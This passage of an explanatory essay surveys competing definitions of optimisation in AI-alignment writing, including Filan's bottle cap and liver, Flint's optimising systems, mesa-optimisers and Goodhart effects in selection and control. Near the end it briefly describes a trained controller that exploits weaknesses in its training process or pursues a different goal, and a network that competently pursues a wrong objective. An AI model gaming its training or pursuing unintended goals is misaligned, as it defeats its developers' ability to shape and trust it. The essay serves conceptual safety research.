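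Wentworth also splits the expected description length into the entropy of the actual outcomes and their divergence from the model. The fair toss in the first column has an entropy of 3 bits and a divergence of 0.25 bits. For coins that are always heads, the entropy is 0 and the divergence is 1.75 bits. The fair coins are closer to the model, but the coins that are always heads have a shorter expected description. His interpretation of optimisation as making the world look like a model is therefore exact only if the entropy can't change. He shows that we can always describe a problem so that the entropy stays fixed. Suppose someone decides whether a screen shows a coin toss or a die roll. The screen's entropy is 1 bit for the coin or 2.58 bits for the die, but if the coin and the die both count as part of the world, the total is 3.58 bits either way.

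One commenter doubted that description length tracks anything people care about. There are about 2⁴⁴ ways to put ten identical rocks into a wall of 100 cubby-holes, one rock to a hole. Filling either the top row or the bottom row narrows these to one, but the top row takes far more work. Wentworth answered that the energy could have done something useful elsewhere, so a full accounting would include that other use. The commenter replied that the same energy could turn one huge die to a chosen face or a thousand small ones. The first removes 2.6 bits of uncertainty and the second about 2,600. A full accounting might explain why energy is valuable, but it wouldn't make bits a measure of how much work a change takes.

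### Sequences of actions

All these measures compare one baseline with one result, but most optimisation takes many steps. In his information theory, Claude Shannon required that the information in two independent events be the sum of the information in each. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought optimisation should have a similar rule, perhaps that the scores for going from one distribution to a second and from the second to a third add up to the score for going straight from the first to the third. They hadn't worked this out and considered it the most interesting direction for future work.

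Yudkowsky's and Garrabrant's scores both fail that version of the rule. Suppose one action raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5, and another then raises it to 0.9.

| Measure | First step | Second step | Total | Both steps as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's average score | 1.66 | 0.90 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| Garrabrant's score | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 2.54 |
| Gain in the chance of success | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

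The gain in the chance of success is the gain in expected utility when success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. It adds up across steps because its scale stays the same when the baseline moves. The bits saved in Wentworth's description length add up for the same reason, as long as α stays fixed. Garrabrant's score doubles if we treat the two steps as one action, so anyone who uses it has to decide what counts as a single action.

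*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, from a 2024 research camp on AI safety, describes the corresponding difficulty for orderings. Suppose one system produces the best state on Monday, the worst on Tuesday and the best on Wednesday, while another produces the second best state every day. The first does better if we compare their best days or their last days, but the second does better if we compare their worst days. We can't average the results, because an ordering doesn't assign numbers to states. We could compare the systems at a single time, but the ordering gives us no basis for choosing that time.

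The same essay considers a reference agent that does nothing. The states that would probably follow on each day form that day's baseline, so we can score each state in bits and add up the scores. But the best system is then the one with the highest total reward, which the essay gives as a reason to doubt that orderings are enough. Altair replied that he never adds up scores along a path, because only the later state matters. If a system cares that something happened on Monday, its memory of Monday is part of Wednesday's state. This reply works only if the ordering covers the system's memory as well as its surroundings, so it doesn't work if we separate the two to compare different agents in the same environment. The essay leaves open when an ordering of states can produce an ordering of whole paths without assigning numbers.

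## How the definitions sort the same cases, and what each is useful for

The table below applies the definitions to ten cases, with a supposed target for each. For the improbability test, the baseline is that all possible results are equally likely. An asterisk marks a verdict that the definition's supporters state, and the other verdicts come from applying the definition to the case. The broadest definition, a process that makes some outcomes more likely, has no column because it includes all ten cases.

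| Case and supposed target | Unlikely by chance | Robust target | Feedback | Internal search | Best explained by the goal | Demski's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a room: evenly spread | No | Barely | No | No | No | Neither |
| Ball in a valley: at the bottom | Yes | Yes* | No | No | No | Neither |
| Bottle cap: water stays in | Yes | No* | No | No* | No | Barely control* |
| Thermostat: 20 degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Borderline* | Control* |
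| Tree: full size | Yes | Yes* | Yes | No* | Yes | Control* |
| Worker's liver: high bank balance | Yes | No answer* | No | No | No | Neither |
| Natural selection: organisms that reproduce well | Yes* | Yes, in stable conditions | Yes | By analogy* | Yes | Selection* |
| Gradient descent: low error | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Borderline | Selection* |
| Chess program: a win | Yes | Against weaker players | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Both* |
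| Lookup table for noughts and crosses: no defeat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes | Control |

Under internal search, the verdict on the chess program is one that Hubinger and colleagues give for planning algorithms in general.

Nearly all the definitions exclude the gas. Suppose each of 100 particles can be in the left or right half of a room. If all arrangements are equally likely, about 96% of them have between 40 and 60 particles on the left, so a result in this range scores only 0.05 bits. A gas that gathered entirely in the left half would score 100 bits.

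The ball passes only the tests of improbability and robustness, and whether it passes the first depends on what the observer knows. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair imagines a planet covered with cloud so that nobody can see the craters. An observer who could see a crater would already expect the probes to roll to the bottom.

The definitions differ most on the thermostat, the tree and the lookup table. All three reach their targets reliably and respond to circumstances, but none searches. The columns for feedback and for goals nearly match, possibly because attributing a goal to a system is most useful for prediction when the system varies its actions and still gets the same result, which usually requires feedback.

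### Filan's bottle cap and liver

Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), wanted a definition that people could check by reading a program's code. He was worried about what Hubinger and colleagues later called mesa-optimisers, and in particular that programmers might use one without knowing it was an optimiser. One purpose of his definition was to help people avoid running such a program, so a test that requires running it would come too late.

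Filan criticises definitions that compare the world with and without a system. By these definitions, a system optimises an objective if the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. He says Yudkowsky's and Oesterheld's definitions are of this type.

Filan's first counterexample, which he credits to Demski, is a bottle cap. Without the cap, the water in the bottle would probably evaporate or spill. The cap makes a large difference to whether the water stays in, so it passes the test. But Filan says it is only a rigid object that some optimiser designed to keep water in.

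Filan admits this example isn't very compelling. Yudkowsky also requires that a goal be the simpler description, but the cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan is uneasy about this requirement because a program can be a poor optimiser in complicated ways and still be easy to predict from its code. He thinks such a program should count as an optimiser.

His second counterexample is his own liver, which is too complex to describe easily as an object. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so it makes his bank balance much higher. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. It is better described as removing toxins and making proteins and digestive chemicals. It affects his bank balance because evolution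 produced bodies that work, and people need a working body to earn a living.

The liver is a decisive counterexample to the definition that simply compares outcomes with and without a system. It is a weaker counterexample to Yudkowsky's full criterion, because money is not the only goal that could explain what a liver does. One commenter suggested that the liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so it is better thought of as optimising health. Livers do the same work in babies and cats, which have no bank accounts, and this supports the commenter's suggestion.

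The commenter added that a definition needs a penalty for complicated goals. Otherwise the most accurate goal for any object would be to have exactly the effects it has. The penalty might depend on the observer, since a list of the liver's chemical tasks is simple to a medical scientist but not to most other people.

Another commenter proposed that an optimiser must sense the state of something, have at least two options and choose between them in a way that tends to raise the objective. The cap is not an optimiser by this definition, because it senses nothing and has only one option. The liver senses the blood but not the bank account, so it is not optimising the bank balance. The causal test described earlier gives the same result for the liver. If an insurer paid the worker more for being ill than the job pays for working, a liver that was optimising the bank balance would stop functioning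 properly, but a real liver would carry on.

### Replies to the two examples

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint gives two reasons to exclude the bottle cap. The target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction, since both consist of the arrangements with the water inside. The bottle is also not robust, because if someone moves a single water molecule outside, nothing brings it back. Flint compares the bottle to a rock on a beach, which holds together but doesn't move towards anything.

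One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, with its own manufacturing equipment, that was determined to stay on its bottle. An ordinary cap comes off if someone tries hard enough, but this one would defeat almost any attempt. If it also screwed itself back on whenever someone removed it, its basin would be larger than its target, so it would be an optimising system by Flint's definition.

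For the liver, Flint takes the system to be the worker together with the whole economy. The basin contains the configurations in which the worker is healthy and wants to make money, and the target is a high bank balance. This system optimises, because the worker can overcome many obstacles. The liver is necessary for this, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver itself is optimising, just as it would be for the fuel pump in a car.

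This avoids the absurd conclusion that the liver is an optimiser, but it doesn't give Filan what he wanted, because someone who inspects a trained controller needs to know what that component does, not only what state the whole world is moving towards. Flint's idea of retargetability could help. A change of mind can make the worker pursue free time instead of money, whereas most changes to the liver only make the worker ill. This is a good reason to look for the goal in the brain, even if neither organ is strictly "the optimiser".

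Hubinger and colleagues reply that the bottle cap was optimised but does not optimise. The same reply applies to the liver, with natural selection in place of the designer. According to a review of Filan's post, the cap example helped to motivate their paper's focus on internal structure. Their definition excludes both the cap and the liver, as Filan wanted, and in principle people could apply it without running the program. Its drawback is that it also excludes the thermostat and the tree.

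A commenter suggested keeping the comparison with and without a system, but using it to identify things "downstream from an optimizer", meaning things that an optimiser produced. Filan objected that the earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust. The commenter answered that the optimiser must also have helped cause the thing, which excludes the crust because nobody made it to build hotels.

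Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists the cap as a difficult case. It would also exclude a capped bottle sitting still, because it requires a system to move up an ordering and the water stays where it is. Its looser description of optimisation as steering the future into a smaller region would not exclude the bottle, because putting on the cap greatly reduces the number of places the water could go.

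The liver is a harder case for Dovetail. *Optimizer* proposes comparing two states that differ only in one region. If only one leads to optimisation, this is good evidence that the region is an optimiser. But a worker with a healthy liver gets richer and one whose liver has failed doesn't, so the comparison would be evidence that the liver is an optimiser. Dovetail says it isn't clear that such a comparison is sufficient, and Filan's liver example shows that it isn't.

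Filan later found a counterexample of the opposite kind, an optimiser that fails the comparison. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. If Filan would win 70% of the time and Shin 99%, removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning by 29 percentage points, but he is obviously not trying to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker.

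A commenter replied that failing to let Shin play would be a mistake if Filan wanted his side to win by any means, but that he might instead want to win by himself, in which case he is optimising well. This reply is weak because Filan doesn't know that Shin is there. The commenter saw the difficulty and gave the example of Alice, who presses a button because everyone has convinced her that it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. An observer who looked only at results would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. The observer has to take her beliefs into account to identify her goal correctly, and finding out what she believes is itself a hard problem.

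In a later review of his own post, Filan said he still endorsed it. As far as he knew, nobody had found the definition he was looking for, one that would let people identify an optimiser by inspecting how it works.

### Banning the word

Some of these disagreements may be only about words. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People who agree about where the man and the squirrel went still argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it.

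Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a term means. His test is to ban the term and its synonyms, then ask the two sides to state a remaining disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. The test doesn't work for a term so basic that the language has no other way to express the disagreement. "Optimiser" is not such a term, since every definition of it uses other words.

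Chalmers suggests giving each meaning of a disputed term its own label. "Optimiser₁" could mean a system that moves robustly towards a target, and "optimiser₂" a system that searches internally. Flint and Hubinger could then agree that a thermostat is an optimiser₁ but not an optimiser₂, and that a ball in a valley recovers from a push and contains no search. Any remaining argument about which of these things is really an optimiser would be only about the word.

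The test also helps with a sceptic who told Filan that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphise things. The sceptic compared bacteria with the bubbles in boiling water, which also grow, move along a gradient, divide and die. The sceptic thought bubbles don't seem alive to us because we understand them completely and can make more whenever we like. Filan replied that he could understand and reproduce a program that runs the UCB algorithm, and it would still seem to him to be an optimisation algorithm. UCB is a method for problems like the multi-armed bandit that chooses the arm whose payoff could plausibly be highest. Both sides can agree that the program compares estimated payoffs and picks an arm. Without the word "optimiser", their remaining disagreement would mostly be about how such a program seems to people who understand it.

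Other disagreements remain even when people avoid the word "optimiser". One is whether a system that reaches its target in enough different situations must contain a search. This question is called the agent structure problem, and it is still unsolved.

People can also disagree about whether a system that searches would keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar conditions more reliably than one that follows rules. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of system and then changing their surroundings. Another factual question is whether trying hard to score well on an imperfect measure goes wrong in the same way under selection and control.

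### Goodhart effects in selection and in control

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. For example, exam results may be a fair guide to what pupils know until a school teaches only what is likely to come up. A measure that stands in for the real goal is a proxy, and a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant distinguished four kinds:

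- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for error in the measurement.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches unusual conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: an action changes the process that linked the proxy to the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends.

Suppose an engineer measures the quality of 1,000 rocket designs, with random errors that vary as much as the quality does. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the design with the best score will measure about 4.6 standard deviations of quality above average, but its true quality will be only about 2.3 above. With only ten designs, the figures are about 2.2 and 1.1. Testing more designs still produces a better rocket here, but the best score also overstates the design's quality by more.

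In a 2019 series of four posts, Manheim asks whether these effects differ between selection and control. He follows a rocket from design to launch. Engineers may solve some early design problems exactly, without search, which he calls direct solution. They then select among designs by running simulations and testing real rockets. During the flight, a guidance system controls the one rocket they launch. His main distinction is that selection can sample an option without affecting the wider system, whereas a controller can sample a state only by moving the system into it, and often can't move it back.

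He thinks regressional and extremal effects are the greater danger in selection. A search for the cheapest route might choose a path so close to the sun that it would kill the crew, or a design too small for people to fit inside. Engineers who remove every possible gram might create a structural weakness that their tests don't reveal. The guidance system is less exposed to regressional effects because it only has to keep the rocket on a path that people have already chosen.

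Causal effects matter more in control, because a controller can't reset the world after a mistake. If it changes its surroundings unexpectedly, it has to act on a model that no longer fits them. Causal effects can also occur in selection. For example, engineers might test so many rockets that the debris endangers later tests.

*What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, the second post in the series, illustrates the difference between extremal and causal effects with a cup of water. Someone tries to fill the cup by getting the water level near the top. If they pour too much, the water spills, which is an extremal failure. If they break the cup against a wall while moving it to catch more water, the failure is causal. Manheim points out that the causal failure doesn't require much optimisation, so limiting how hard a system optimises would not prevent it.

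Demski replied that it might make most sense to apply Goodhart's law only to selection, with a possible exception for causal effects. A selection process gets explicit feedback, which people can compare with what they really want. A controller's goal is often just an observer's interpretation, so it is less clear what would count as the proxy and what as the goal. He later withdrew part of this and said only that applying the categories to controllers is more complicated.

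Controllers are not completely exempt from Goodhart effects, because even a thermostat can produce one. Suppose its sensor is on the wall above the heater. While the heater is off, the sensor measures the room's temperature correctly. When the heater comes on, warm air rises past the sensor, which soon reads 20 degrees, and the thermostat turns the heater off while the rest of the room is still cold. The reading is a proxy for what the owner wants, a warm room. The thermostat has broken the link between the two without searching, so this is a causal Goodhart effect in a pure controller.

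Manheim's final post considers a selection process that produces a controller with its own objective. The controller might use a simpler model than the selection process, and so make mistakes that the selection process could have avoided. It might also be clever enough to exploit weaknesses in the selection process's model, or it might pursue a different goal. Self-driving cars could have this structure if designers trained a network, put it in cars and used data from the road to improve the next version. The data would help correct the network over time, but each car would still have to drive with the version it had.

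Manheim's series uses examples and arguments to make a plausible case that selection and control fail in different ways, but it doesn't measure how often each failure occurs. He says he wrote it partly to clear up his own confusion. He also says it is hard to compare how much optimisation two processes apply. A detailed search of one small area may miss a far better area that a coarser search finds. A commenter warned that a real technique may not have the flaws its category suggests, and may have others, and recommended using the categories mainly to think of possible problems.

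### Which meaning should have the word?

Chalmers recommends listing the roles people want X to play and finding out what can play each one, instead of asking what X is. He expects most contested terms in philosophy to have several useful concepts near them. The proposed definitions of "optimisation" also suit different roles.

Altair proposes using "optimisation" broadly and treating agents as a subclass. This is the best choice for a general theory, because its results would cover evolution, computer programs and balls in craters. The broad usage is less helpful for warnings about AI, since being in the same class as a ball implies almost nothing about how dangerous a system is. Dovetail's *Optimization* therefore adds that not all optimisation is dangerous and that agents seem especially dangerous.

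In *Selection vs Control*, Demski wants separate terms for selection and control because he judges an algorithm differently depending on its purpose. Separate terms also help people remember to measure the two kinds of process differently and, if Manheim is right, give them some idea of what is likely to go wrong. Chess programs and natural selection do not fit the division neatly, but Demski does not claim that it is the "one true distinction". He recommends studying several distinctions and working out what each implies for safety.

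Flint would keep "optimising system" and drop "optimiser" as a basic concept. This is most helpful for things like trees, in which no part directs the rest, and it avoids disputes over whether a liver counts as an optimiser. He also uses the term to extend the researcher Eric Drexler's argument that many intelligent systems are not agents with goals. Flint places optimising systems between intelligent systems in general and agents. A network that recognises faces is an AI system but not an optimising system, a tree is an optimising system but not an agent, and a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place is an agent. The middle group matters to Flint because its members can reshape the world even without a central mind. But people who want to repair or restrain such a system still need to know which part to change.

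Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimiser" for systems that search. This gives researchers something definite to look for inside a trained network, although it is difficult to find. The definition also distinguishes having a purpose from pursuing a goal, as people ordinarily do when they say that a chair is designed to be comfortable but not that it is trying to be. And it draws attention to systems that could invent a new way to reach the wrong objective, which a fixed list of rules cannot do.

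Most of these terms are compatible. A thermostat can be both an optimising system and a controller while containing no search, and describing it that way is more informative than saying whether it is an optimiser. The proposals conflict mainly over what "optimiser" should mean when it is used without explanation. Chalmers notes that such choices can have practical effects when a word carries strong associations. Someone who hears that a trained network "is not an optimiser" may assume that it can't competently pursue the wrong thing, but Barnett's network competently collects useless keys without any search.
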